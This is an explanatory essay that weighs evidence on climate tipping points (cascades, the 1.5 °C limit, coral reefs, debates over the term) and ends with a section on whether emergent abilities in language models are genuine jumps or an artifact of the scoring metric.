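Direct links between elements can also cause a cascade, without any extra global warming. In *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*, Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021) modelled four elements: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the AMOC and the Amazon rainforest. Each follows an equation much like the two-state model. Warming pushes an element towards its threshold, and the push becomes stronger or weaker when a linked element tips.

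In the two-state model, an element tips at F = 0.385. If warming has brought it to 0.30, it will tip if a neighbour's tipping adds 0.10, but not if it adds only 0.05. A link can therefore lower the temperature at which an element tips. For an element that would tip at 3 °C by itself, a push of 0.10 is equivalent to about 0.8 °C of warming, which lowers its threshold to 2.2 °C.

Nobody knows the exact thresholds or how strong these links really are. Wunderling's team ran more than 3.5 million simulations of the model with different combinations of thresholds, link strengths and link patterns, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Tipping points* (2021). The ice sheets most often started the cascades. A notice on the journal's website called the risk of cascades under global warming "enormous".

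The simulations do not show that a tipping cascade is highly probable. They differ mainly in what the researchers assumed, so the share that produce a cascade is the share of those assumptions that lead to one. That share would equal the real probability only if the researchers had sampled each assumption in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The equations also give every tipping element a threshold, so researchers can use the model to study the consequences of tipping points but not to test whether they exist. Global temperature is an input to the model, so a cascade in it means that, say, an ice sheet and an ocean current both tip, which would be a disaster but would not necessarily make the planet hotter.

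In the Potsdam Institute's *Tipping elements can destabilize each other, leading to climate domino effects*, Ricarda Winkelmann, one of the researchers, called the analysis conservative because it leaves out several interactions and tipping elements. More elements would give a cascade more ways to spread, but other omissions make the model too prone to tipping. For example, it treats the Amazon as a single unit, although a real forest can lose some regions and keep others.

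### How strong the links are

In 2024, Wunderling, von der Heydt and colleagues assessed the links between tipping elements one by one in *Climate tipping point interactions and cascades*, and judged 13 to be destabilising, 2 stabilising and 4 unclear. They concluded that cascades "cannot be ruled out" over centuries to millennia at 1.5 to 2 °C of warming, or sooner above 2 °C. They also said it was speculative that a cascade could reorganise the global climate.

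A count of 13 to 2 is weak evidence of the overall effect, because one strong link can outweigh several weak ones. The link from Greenland to the AMOC is one of the best understood, and its strength depends on how fast the ice melts. Greenland holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 7 metres, and Armstrong McKay and colleagues expect a collapse to take 1,000 to 10,000 years. The meltwater would average about 0.08 Sv over 1,000 years, or 0.008 Sv (close to the present rate) over 10,000 years.

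Even the faster melting would be far too little to tip the AMOC in van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra's original model, but it could be enough after their correction of 0.45 Sv. Whether Greenland can tip the AMOC therefore depends mostly on how close the AMOC is to its threshold, which nobody knows. Most climate models may also understate the effect of meltwater, because their grids are too coarse to simulate the small eddies that carry it to where surface water sinks.

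The link from the AMOC back to Greenland is stabilising, because a weaker AMOC brings less heat north, which cools Greenland and slows its melting. A diagram of falling dominoes cannot show this kind of link. A collapse of the AMOC, the element with the most links to others, would also probably lower the planet's average temperature slightly, which would work against a hothouse.

Researchers have since revised some of the links. The 2025 assessment by Armstrong McKay and colleagues covers 20 interactions, and the AMOC is involved in 45% of them. It still classes most as destabilising but lists two more that may be stabilising. Meltwater from West Antarctica may help keep the AMOC going, and a weaker AMOC may bring rain to the southern Amazon and offset some of the drying there. The assessment also describes a new feedback loop, in which thawing permafrost releases greenhouse gases, the warming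 melts Arctic sea ice, and the darker Arctic absorbs more heat, which thaws more permafrost.

A long chain of links is fragile when the sign of a link can change within a few years. If four links each had an independent 70% chance of working as described, the chance that all four would do so would be about 24%.

Most of the evidence also comes from natural variability or gradual change. Researchers know, for example, how rainfall responds when the AMOC weakens somewhat, and they extrapolate to a collapse. Wunderling and colleagues noted in their 2024 review that this is difficult to justify, because it assumes small responses can predict very large ones in a climate nonlinear enough to have tipping points.

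Past climates provide the best evidence that linked changes happen. During the last ice age, the North Atlantic region repeatedly jumped between cold and warm phases lasting 1,000 to 4,000 years. These jumps seem to have involved sea ice, the ocean and the atmosphere, and their effects were global. But they occurred in a much icier world, and they reversed. *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the 2023 Global Tipping Points report found little empirical evidence of cascades.

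### The critics' estimate

Seaver Wang and colleagues reviewed ten proposed tipping elements in 2023 and estimated how much warming several of them would add. According to Global Tipping Points' *Potential for Earth system tipping points to magnify or accelerate impacts* (2023), Wang's team entered emissions from permafrost, seafloor methane and the Amazon into a simple climate model, along with the extra sunlight absorbed as Arctic sea ice disappears.

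On a path close to current policies, the world warmed by about 3.0 °C by 2100, and these elements added 0.13 °C. By 2300, they added 0.24 °C to a warming of 3.5 °C. Under very high emissions, they added 0.52 °C to 8.5 °C by 2300. Even with the highest assumptions, they added less than a tenth as much warming as other causes did. Human emissions and the climate's basic sensitivity to them had a far larger effect on warming.

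These numbers are not comparable with the 2018 figure of 0.47 °C because they leave out weakening carbon uptake. They also depend heavily on assumptions. *Mechanisms, evidence, and impacts of climate tipping elements* (Wang and Hausfather, 2020), an earlier version of the review, gave 0.54 °C by 2100 under high emissions, compared with 0.21 °C in the published version. The calculation could not have produced a cascade because Wang's team set each element's contribution in advance and did not let the elements affect one another. It also excluded ice sheet loss, boreal forest loss, and AMOC collapse.

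An essay on tipping points from the Breakthrough Institute, where Wang and Hausfather both worked, argues more broadly that scientists have identified no approaching point after which warming would continue beyond human control. It quotes the IPCC's finding of "no evidence of abrupt change" in global temperature projections for the next century. The IPCC also judged that abrupt changes in the carbon cycle would very likely matter less than uncertainty about future emissions.

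This argument is strong for the next century but weaker over longer periods. Most of the models behind the projections lack ice sheets that respond to the climate, so they cannot simulate a cascade that starts with an ice sheet. They are also too slow to simulate thousands of years.

### The hothouse returns in 2026

The commentary by Ripple and colleagues revived the claim. It shares three authors with the 2018 paper, and Wunderling is also an author. It reports no new simulations. Ripple and colleagues list 16 tipping elements, ten of which could add to global warming, and argue that several may be closer to tipping than scientists once thought. They write that science has no "precise answer" to whether the world is now at risk of crossing planetary tipping points.

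They distinguish a hothouse trajectory from a hothouse state, two ideas that the original name combined. The trajectory is a path on which feedbacks have committed the planet to much higher temperatures in the long run, and the state is where that path ends, possibly in the far future. People could therefore cross the point of no return long before the extreme heat arrived. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, blurred the distinction by describing the trajectory as a scenario in which temperatures remain about 5 °C above pre-industrial levels.

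The commentary's evidence for a cascade is mostly the evidence already described. It cites a finding that temporarily overshooting temperature targets could raise tipping risks by up to 72%, but that figure comes from another conceptual network model, and a relative increase does not show the size of the initial risk. Its main example runs from melting Arctic ice to a weaker AMOC and then to drought and dieback in the Amazon. According to the supplement, however, there is currently more evidence that a weaker AMOC would help the forest in the southern Amazon, so the example applies, at most, to the north. The supplement also notes that the listed feedbacks and tipping points overlap and should not simply be added up.

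According to Inside Climate News' *Accelerated Global Warming Could Lock Earth Into a Hothouse Future*, William Ripple told reporters that the Earth could be entering a one-way trajectory in which processes such as ice-sheet collapse continue even if the average temperature stabilises. This is well supported, but evidence that an ice sheet can keep melting in a stable climate is not enough to establish that the climate would keep warming by itself.

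### A low probability of a very bad outcome

Swinda Falkena, a climate scientist at Utrecht University who worked on the 2024 review but not on the commentary, told Eos that a hothouse trajectory is unlikely. She thought such a severe outcome still deserves attention if it is plausible at all. Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues compare this with how other fields treat unlikely risks. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected once in 200 years, and engineers design nuclear plants for hazards expected once in 10,000 years. By those standards, an unlikely planetary threshold can still be worth avoiding.

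The comparison with insurance is a good reason to study cascades and to avoid warming the planet enough to find out where they begin. It isn't evidence that one begins at 2 °C. It also works only if people describe the risk as unlikely and poorly known, because insurers plan for a once-in-200-years loss without forecasting it for this year.

Feedbacks are a danger even if warming never comes near the threshold for a cascade. The 2018 estimates give a gain of 0.24, which means that to keep total warming to 2 °C, people can cause only about 1.5 °C of it themselves, because feedbacks will add the rest. To the extent that climate targets ignore those feedbacks, the world has to cut emissions faster than planned.

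## The 1.5 °C limit, coral reefs and the dispute over the term

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2 °C and to try to keep it below 1.5 °C. Small island states had campaigned for the lower figure because rising seas threaten their existence. Worries about tipping points may have contributed, but Kopp and colleagues trace both numbers mainly to evidence of economic harm and concern for vulnerable people. That makes 1.5 °C a policy benchmark, chosen to guide action. It is similar to a speed limit, since crashes get worse with every extra kilometre per hour, with no abrupt change at the limit itself.

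Many people nevertheless treat 1.5 °C as a physical threshold. Interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest that participants in international climate negotiations often confused the negotiated targets with tipping points. Kopp and colleagues also found the phrase "the 1.5 °C tipping point" in news reports and scientific studies.

### What the 2022 review found at 1.5 °C

The title of a much-cited review may have added to the confusion. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, estimated thresholds for 16 tipping elements. These are some of their estimates:

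| Tipping element | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 0.8–3.0 °C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 1.0–3.0 °C |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C | 1.0–2.0 °C |
| Barents Sea winter ice | 1.6 °C | 1.5–1.7 °C |
| AMOC | 4.0 °C | 1.4–8.0 °C |
| Arctic winter sea ice | 6.3 °C | 4.5–8.7 °C |

"Exceeding 1.5 °C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points" calls tipping "likely" once warming passes the central estimate of the threshold and "possible" once it enters the estimated range. By that rule, warming of 1.5 to 2 °C makes six tipping points likely and four more possible. Several central estimates are 1.5 °C, so the number of likely tipping points jumps at that level, and in that sense the title is accurate.

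If Greenland's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 3.0 °C, each tenth of a degree in that range adds about 4.5 percentage points to the chance of crossing it. Warming from 1.5 to 1.6 °C therefore raises that chance no more than warming from 1.4 to 1.5 °C. Barents Sea ice is the only element in the table whose range starts at 1.5 °C, and that weak estimate comes from just two climate models.

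Kopp and colleagues call the title "provocative" and point out that the review found nothing physically special about 1.5 °C. When the review appeared, the world had warmed by about 1.1 °C, already inside five of the ranges. Armstrong McKay's team itself wrote that even the 1.5 °C goal "is not safe". A reader who takes the title to mean that the danger begins abruptly at 1.5 °C will conclude that 1.4 °C is safe, which is the opposite of what the team found. Future Earth gave its press release a similar headline, *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming*, but warned in the opening paragraph that risks rise with each tenth of a degree.

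The difference affects what people might do to stay under the limit. Kopp and colleagues imagine that scientists knew of a threshold at exactly 1.50 °C, beyond which ice sheets and reefs were lost. It might then be worth taking extreme measures to stop at 1.49 °C, even spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The real thresholds are so uncertain that avoiding the last hundredth of a degree would bring very little benefit, which makes emergency measures to stay under the limit much harder to justify.

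### Crossing a threshold briefly

The 2022 thresholds describe what would eventually happen if warming stayed at a given level. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox asked what would happen if warming came back down, in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (2025). They treated each threshold as a fold, as in the two-state model, where a system can return to its old state if the pressure drops soon enough.

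The further the pressure overshoots the threshold, the sooner it must fall back to avoid tipping. In the two-state model, if F rises and falls smoothly and peaks 0.01 above the threshold of 0.385, the system avoids tipping as long as F spends less than about 15 units of time above the threshold. If F peaks four times as far above it, at 0.04, the limit is about half as long, and the same relationship holds near folds in general.

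The time available also depends on how quickly the system responds. Ritchie and colleagues combined this theory with the 2022 estimates of each element's threshold and its timescale, which for Greenland is about 10,000 years. They first calculated how many elements would eventually tip if warming settled at a constant level:

| Warming | Most likely number, if warming stays there | Most likely number, if it peaks there and spends 100 years above 1.5 °C |
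|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 1–4 | – |
| 2.0 °C | 4–7 | 2–4 |
| 2.7 °C | 7–10 | not given |
| 3.0 °C | 8–11 | 4 |
| about 4 °C | 10–13 | not given |

The values in the middle column don't jump at 1.5 °C, but they rise fastest between 1.5 and 2 °C, so the half degree that negotiators argued over in Paris matters.

The overshoot results depend on how quickly each element responds to warming. Fast-responding elements, especially coral reefs and the currents south of Greenland, can tolerate very little overshoot. The slowest elements tip only after warming has stayed above 1.5 °C for about 1,000 years, or more than 10,000 years for the Greenland ice sheet. If warming peaked below 2.5 °C and spent less than 30 years above 1.5 °C, the world might avoid all the tipping points in the analysis.

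That last case would be very hard to achieve, because a peak near 2.5 °C within 30 years would require a degree of warming in about 15 years and a degree of cooling in the next 15. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that some of their overshoots are implausible even with carbon dioxide removal. They also left out interactions between elements and assumed that each has a fixed threshold, an assumption that van Westen's simulations call into question for the AMOC. Their numbers are better evidence that an overshoot's duration matters than that any particular overshoot is safe. According to The Ecologist's *Climate nears tipping points*, a later review concluded that temperatures must eventually fall to around 1 °C above pre-industrial levels.

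### Whether coral reefs have tipped

In October 2025, Timothy Lenton and his co-editors wrote in the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* that warm-water coral reefs "are crossing their thermal tipping point" at 1.4 °C of warming. News reports presented this as the first climate tipping point the world had reached.

Corals get most of their food from algae that live in their tissue. When the water is too warm, they expel the algae and turn white, which is called bleaching. If the heat lasts, they starve. The claim rested mainly on a lower estimate of the threshold and on a global bleaching event. The team now put the threshold at about 1.2 °C, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. The bleaching event began in 2023 and exposed more than 80% of the world's reef area to enough heat to cause bleaching. Corals can survive this exposure if the water cools in time, but repeated heatwaves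 leave them less time to recover.

This is strong evidence of severe damage but weaker evidence of self-sustaining change, because the heat kills the corals directly. There are feedbacks on individual reefs, but a dead reef in Australia does not cause bleaching in the Caribbean. Seaweed can take over where corals have died. Abrams and colleagues also note that young corals need existing reef structure to settle on, so a degraded reef does not regain its old mix of species just because the water gets cleaner.

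Armstrong McKay's team accepted this in 2022. They classed reefs as a regional tipping element because a similar rise in temperature pushes many reefs past their own thresholds at nearly the same time. They did not class frozen methane under the seabed as one, because its local thresholds are spread widely and the total release stays roughly proportional to warming. Whether the world's reefs share a tipping point therefore depends on how tightly their individual thresholds cluster. The earlier example of 1,000 patches of permafrost showed the same difference, between thresholds packed into a fifth of a degree and thresholds spread over five degrees.

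Several reef scientists doubt that reefs' thresholds cluster so tightly. Tim McClanahan, who has studied East African reefs for decades, argued in a 2024 commentary that scientists should reconsider and rescale their climate predictions for reefs. Kopp and colleagues cite the commentary to argue that focusing on single thresholds can hide how complex and varied ecosystems are. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland told The Guardian in 2025 that reefs were in decline, but corals showed some ability to adapt and some reefs might remain viable even at 2 °C.

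These objections do little to reduce the concern about reefs. In 2018 the IPCC projected that reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90% at 1.5 °C and by more than 99% at 2 °C. Even if a minority of reefs do much better than that, the decline of the rest would matter to the hundreds of millions of people who depend on reefs for their livelihoods. The disagreement is mainly over how much reef will survive and whether one global temperature can describe the loss.

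The advice in the 2025 report also fits poorly with a single point of no return. Its editors recommend less fishing and less nutrient pollution to make reefs more resilient, which means the critical temperature depends on local conditions. They also write that cooling the planet towards 1 °C could prevent the permanent loss of reefs. By their account, reefs can be past the threshold and still recoverable. Readers of the headlines could easily have concluded that the reefs were already lost.

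### Looking for thresholds in ecological data

In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (2020), Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues looked for thresholds across a wide range of ecosystems, not just reefs. They combined 36 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, with more than 4,600 measurements in total of how pressures such as warming or added nutrients affect natural communities. If thresholds were common and easy to see, the effects should have become suddenly larger and more variable above some level of pressure. They rarely found this. The effects mostly grew steadily with the pressure, and they varied a lot even when it was weak.

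The finding is weaker evidence against tipping points than the title suggests. Hillebrand and colleagues also created artificial data that contained thresholds, and found that a little random variation was enough to hide them. Pooling the data makes thresholds even harder to detect, because ecosystems that tip at different levels can produce a smooth average, as the permafrost patches do. The study therefore can't show that thresholds are rare in nature, but it does show that managers usually can't identify them from the data. Hillebrand's team concluded that ecologists should stop expecting thresholds to show how much pressure is safe.

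In a published reply, Steven Lade and colleagues (2021) argued that measurements like these can still help to set safe limits. If damage rises steadily with pressure, people can decide how much damage they will accept and set a limit accordingly, much as they do for driving speeds. The limit would be a benchmark and would not require a threshold.

### The critics and Lenton's reply

Kopp and colleagues want researchers to use the term "tipping point" much less. They complain that it now covers the collapse of an ocean current, the spread of electric cars, reductions in food waste and the failure of insurance markets. Some of these changes are neither abrupt nor irreversible, and it is unclear what anyone learns by studying them together. They also object that the word "point", borrowed from mathematics, suggests more precision than the estimates have.

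Kopp and colleagues worry most about what happens after the world passes 1.5 °C. If people believe that scientists have called 1.5 °C a tipping point and then see nothing happen, Kopp told Grist, scientists could lose credibility just when the dangers are growing. Research on weather warnings has found that false alarms can weaken trust in later ones. Kopp and colleagues present the loss of credibility as a hypothesis that researchers should test. The world has already spent 12 months above 1.5 °C, but the Paris limit refers to the long-term average, which will probably pass 1.5 °C within a few years.

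The 2025 Global Tipping Points report shows why critics of the term are concerned. It says that every fraction of a degree matters, but also that overshooting 1.5 °C puts the world in "a danger zone". Readers could easily take the second statement to mean that the danger starts at 1.5 °C, rather than increasing with each fraction of a degree.

Kopp and colleagues also object that a tipping point is useful for policy only if someone would act differently on learning that it was about to be crossed. Coastal planners might, but some already allow for rapid ice loss without any special policy for tipping points. For most other proposed tipping points, the only available responses are to cut emissions faster, which is worth doing anyway, or to intervene in the climate directly.

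Lenton told Grist that the critics had misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to clarify the term. He wrote that tipping points "are real" and "well established in both climate and social systems". He feared that readers of the critique might think tipping points did not exist. In his experience, the concept helps people understand the risks.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Kopp and colleagues accept that the AMOC may have more than one stable state and that the loss of an ice sheet can sustain itself. They object to the term and how people use it, so showing that some tipping points are real doesn't answer their objection. But Lenton has reason to worry about the impression they give, because Kopp also told Grist that tipping points are not "some inherent property of the world", which many readers would take to mean that they don't exist.

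Abrams and colleagues, a group that includes Lenton, gave a fuller answer in 2026. They concede that claims of a single fixed threshold oversimplify, and they reserve the term "tipping point" for changes with three properties: a self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. This definition is stricter than the IPCC's. It excludes the adoption of smartphones, for example, which had feedbacks and lock-in but no sharp threshold. However, their own table of examples still gives the AMOC a single threshold of "~4 °C", without the wide range. The entry for coral reefs is more careful and gives a threshold of 1 to 2 °C of local warming.

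### How people respond to the term

Scientists adopted the term "tipping point" partly to convey urgency. There is little evidence that it does so better than other descriptions of climate change, or that it does harm.

Kopp and colleagues describe two studies. In a survey of the British public, Rob Bellamy (2023) found that people knew less about tipping points than about climate change in general, and had more doubt that society could respond effectively. Formanski and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned people to read about gradual climate change, climate change with tipping points, or nothing about climate change. The two groups who read about climate change did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought it was or in whether they believed action could help.

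That result supports neither the idea that talk of tipping points spurs people to act nor Kopp's hypothesis that it makes them give up. However, a single short text may be too weak a test of the effect of years of headlines.

A smaller study, *An Up-HILL Battle* by Macneill, Martin and colleagues, examined what people think the words mean, using focus groups with 29 staff of the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. Eight small teams were given cards with scientific and dictionary definitions of six unnamed terms and asked to match the pairs and suggest the term for each. No team matched more than four of the six pairs. Half the teams matched the two definitions of "tipping point" and named the term. No team did this for "collapse" or "shutdown", which researchers often use about the AMOC, although three teams guessed "collapse" and one guessed "shutdown" from the dictionary definition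 alone.

When participants wrote down what the terms meant to them, the most common answers for "tipping point" were "point of no return" and "irreversible", and 26 answers for "abrupt" mentioned "sudden". The scientific definition of "abrupt" requires only that a change be much faster than usual for that system, so an abrupt change in an ice sheet could take centuries. Some participants felt that scientists were misleading the public. One participant, a scientist in a related field, objected that the scientific definition of "irreversible" did not match how they understood the word.

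The participants were volunteers from a single organisation, so their answers can't be generalised to the public. But they work at a weather and climate agency, so people outside it would probably find the terms at least as confusing. Stocker, Jones and colleagues, including Lenton, had already noted in *Reflecting on the Science of Climate Tipping Points* (2024) that scientists and the public perceive tipping points differently.

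Macneill and colleagues recommend "self-accelerating change" instead of "abrupt" in most cases, and advise against "collapse" and "shutdown" altogether. They doubt that "tipping point" is the best term, but kept it in their glossary because it is too well established to replace. Kopp has suggested "potential surprises", which avoids false precision but does not convey feedbacks or persistence.

### A test for tipping

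Börner and Dijkstra propose to keep the term and make it testable by defining a tipping event instead of a tipping point. A tipping event is a lasting departure from a linear response, driven by an amplifying feedback. Researchers can observe such an event, while they usually have to infer a tipping point.

To apply the test, a researcher needs a record of the pressure, F, and of some measure of the system, x. The researcher then fits a model in which the system responds in proportion to the pressure, with a delay:

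m dx/dt = −(x − x*) + βF

Here x* is the resting state when F is zero, β is the sensitivity to pressure, and m is how long the system takes to respond. The system has tipped if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The linear model fits the record before the transition.
2. The same model fails during the transition and keeps failing afterwards, for at least as long as the transition took.
3. A linear model with a new resting state fits the later period.
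4. The researcher can attribute the departure to a known amplifying feedback that works at the right speed.

In the two-state model, x moves from −1 to −0.79 as F rises slowly from 0 to 0.30. A straight line through those values predicts −0.72 at F = 0.40, but the system ends up near 1.16. The system has tipped because the gap of almost 1.9 does not close, a new straight line works well around the high state, and the term x is the amplifying feedback. Arctic summer ice does not meet the second condition, because it has so far shrunk roughly in proportion to emissions and a linear model can therefore account for its long-term loss.

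The fourth condition matters because a curve can look like tipping even when no feedback causes it. The reversible curve x = tanh(10F) is flat, then steep, then flat again, so it could meet the other three conditions. Börner and Dijkstra would count such a shift as tipping if a feedback caused it, even though it reverses when the pressure does. The new definition clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because Abrams and colleagues would still exclude any shift that doesn't persist when the pressure falls.

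Börner and Dijkstra also tried the test on the climate model in which van Westen's team had simulated AMOC collapses. They fitted a linear model with added oscillations to a moderate-emissions run, in which the circulation weakened and recovered. When they applied that linear model to a high-emissions run, it underestimated the weakening by more than 5 Sv, and the gap persisted. The salt-advection feedback explains the difference, so they classed the high-emissions run as tipping.

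In another set of runs, with more fresh water added to the North Atlantic, the classification depended on which linear model was used. A model with oscillations lasting decades classified the runs wrongly, while one with oscillations lasting centuries classified them correctly. A researcher with only a few decades of real measurements would have no good way to choose between the two models.

The test also works only in hindsight. Reefs have been declining for decades, and they would have to remain in a new state for a comparable time before anyone could confirm that they had tipped. Waiting for that confirmation would be a very poor way to protect them, so the test is more useful for checking claims that something has already tipped than for deciding when to act.

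Börner and Dijkstra think precision matters because, if researchers keep using tipping theory loosely, it could suffer "the same fate" as catastrophe theory. That theory, developed by the French mathematician René Thom, became famous in the 1970s as a general explanation of how gradual pressure produces a sudden jump. Enthusiasts applied it to biology, stock markets, psychology and linguistics. Critics soon objected that many of these applications had little justification and predicted little. In 1977 *Science* ran an article on the theory headlined "The Emperor Has No Clothes", and interest in the theory collapsed.

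Thom's mathematics was sound. The fold in the two-state model is the simplest of his catastrophes, and researchers still use it to study ice sheets and ocean currents. Thirty years after the backlash, the economist J. Barkley Rosser reviewed what had happened in his field and asked whether economists had rejected the useful parts of the theory along with the bad.

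## Emergent abilities in language models: real jumps or an effect of the metric

The best-known threshold claim in AI is that language models gain some abilities abruptly as they grow. Pretraining loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, text and computation. But according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Deep Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that performance on individual tasks often improved abruptly while the overall loss declined as expected. Later that year, a group made up largely of Google researchers named these "emergent abilities".

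### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They wrote that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a scaling curve, the score stays at chance level over a long range of model sizes and then climbs well above it. They likened this change to a phase transition.

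Calling an ability emergent implies that a threshold exists and that change past it is abrupt, the first two of the five claims that "threshold" can contain. Whether the change is self-sustaining or irreversible is barely relevant, because each point on a scaling curve is a separate model, and a good score at one size does not raise the score at the next. Even a vertical curve would lack the amplifying feedback that Börner and Dijkstra require to count a change as tipping.

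OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters.

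Later in 2022, Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* listed all the cases found by then. The list has 67 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced set of more than 200 tests, along with 51 MMLU subjects, 7 other tasks, and 12 techniques that help only large models.

Wei and colleagues did not claim that an ability always appears at the same model size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions at first seemed to work only at 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got similar behaviour from a different kind of model with 11 billion. The threshold therefore depends on how a model is trained, much as the Amazon's deforestation threshold depends on temperature and rainfall.

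A model's failure on a task was also a poor predictor of whether larger models would fail. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times as much training computation.

### How marking can turn a steady gain into a jump

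In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Their argument starts from the fact that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Suppose that this loss, ℓ, falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters, N:

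ℓ = (c/N)^a

Here c and a are positive constants. The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−ℓ), which also rises smoothly with size. But many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the chance of that is

p^L = e^(−Lℓ)

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
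|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90 has halved its errors, but its score on a test that grades whole answers barely changes. When per-token accuracy rises from 0.95 to 0.99, a gain of only 0.04, that score more than doubles. Counting wrong tokens would show steady progress throughout. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not, but the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

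Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in scores even when each answer is a single token. A model usually gets one point if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and zero otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score on that question from zero to one. If this probability passes 0.5 on many questions at about the same model size, the total score jumps.

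The formula fits one famous case surprisingly well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for 13 billion, and 80% for 175 billion. Wei's list includes GPT-3 models of roughly these sizes. The middle model used about 1.9 times as much training computation as the smallest, and the largest used 13.6 times as much as the middle one.

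According to the formula, ln(1/score) equals Lℓ, so it should fall as a power of computation. It was 4.6 for the smallest model, which scored 1%, and 2.5 for the next, which scored 8%. If it kept falling at the same rate, the largest model would reach 0.23, which corresponds to a score of 79%, and the actual score was 80%. The close match is partly luck, because the 1% may have been rounded from anything between 0.5 and 1.5%, which gives predictions from 72 to 88%. The prediction was also made in hindsight and covers only one task. Still, the apparent leap from 8 to 80% is about what a smooth trend through the two low scores implies.

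The same formula limits how much of a jump all-or-nothing marking can explain. On a logarithmic axis, a longer answer shifts the rise towards larger models but does not make it steeper. The steepness depends on a, which measures how quickly the loss on the task falls with model size. For three-digit addition, a is about 0.9, and the score climbs from 10 to 90% as the model grows about 29-fold. If a were 0.4, the same climb would require the model to grow more than 2,000-fold. A score that rises sharply within one or two steps in model size therefore usually means that errors per token were also falling fast, even though all-or-nothing marking hides the early part of that improvement.

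### Too few questions and too few models

A test with n questions cannot measure an accuracy much below 1/n. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.80 correctly answers about 1.2% of questions that require 20 correct tokens. It has a 56% chance of scoring zero on a 50-question test, but on a 1,000-question test it would get about 12 right, and nobody would conclude that it lacked the ability altogether. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues classed as emergent had only 32 questions.

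Researchers also had few models to compare. Of the 51 MMLU subjects on Wei's list, 44 are there because the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla beat chance on them. The next smaller version had 7 billion parameters and used about 1/66 of the training computation. With no model in between, even a steady rise in scores would look like a jump. Those 44 entries are therefore weak evidence of abruptness, although they show that the larger model could do something the smaller one could not.

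In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a 2023 reply to critics, Wei conceded that a model with one extra parameter would not suddenly gain an ability. He still thought the pattern was notable, because the rise can't be predicted from the flat stretch before it. To answer critics who attributed the abruptness to the logarithmic axis, he replotted the GPT-3 arithmetic scores on a linear axis, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible.

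### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. They first had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they marked whole answers right or wrong, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. Performance improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many tokens had to be changed, added or deleted to correct them. Testing on more questions showed that even the smallest model beat chance on whole answers. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

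In their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues examined all of BIG-Bench and found possible emergence on at most five of its 39 metrics. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match with the target text and picking the correct option, accounted for more than 92% of hand-labelled cases of emergence. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics. A more direct check used multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump. The jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

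In their third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, with an error that shrank smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a suitable cutoff, the networks seemed to suddenly acquire the ability to reconstruct images. Another set of networks classified handwritten characters, and their accuracy on single characters increased steadily. Accuracy appeared to jump when a network got credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly.

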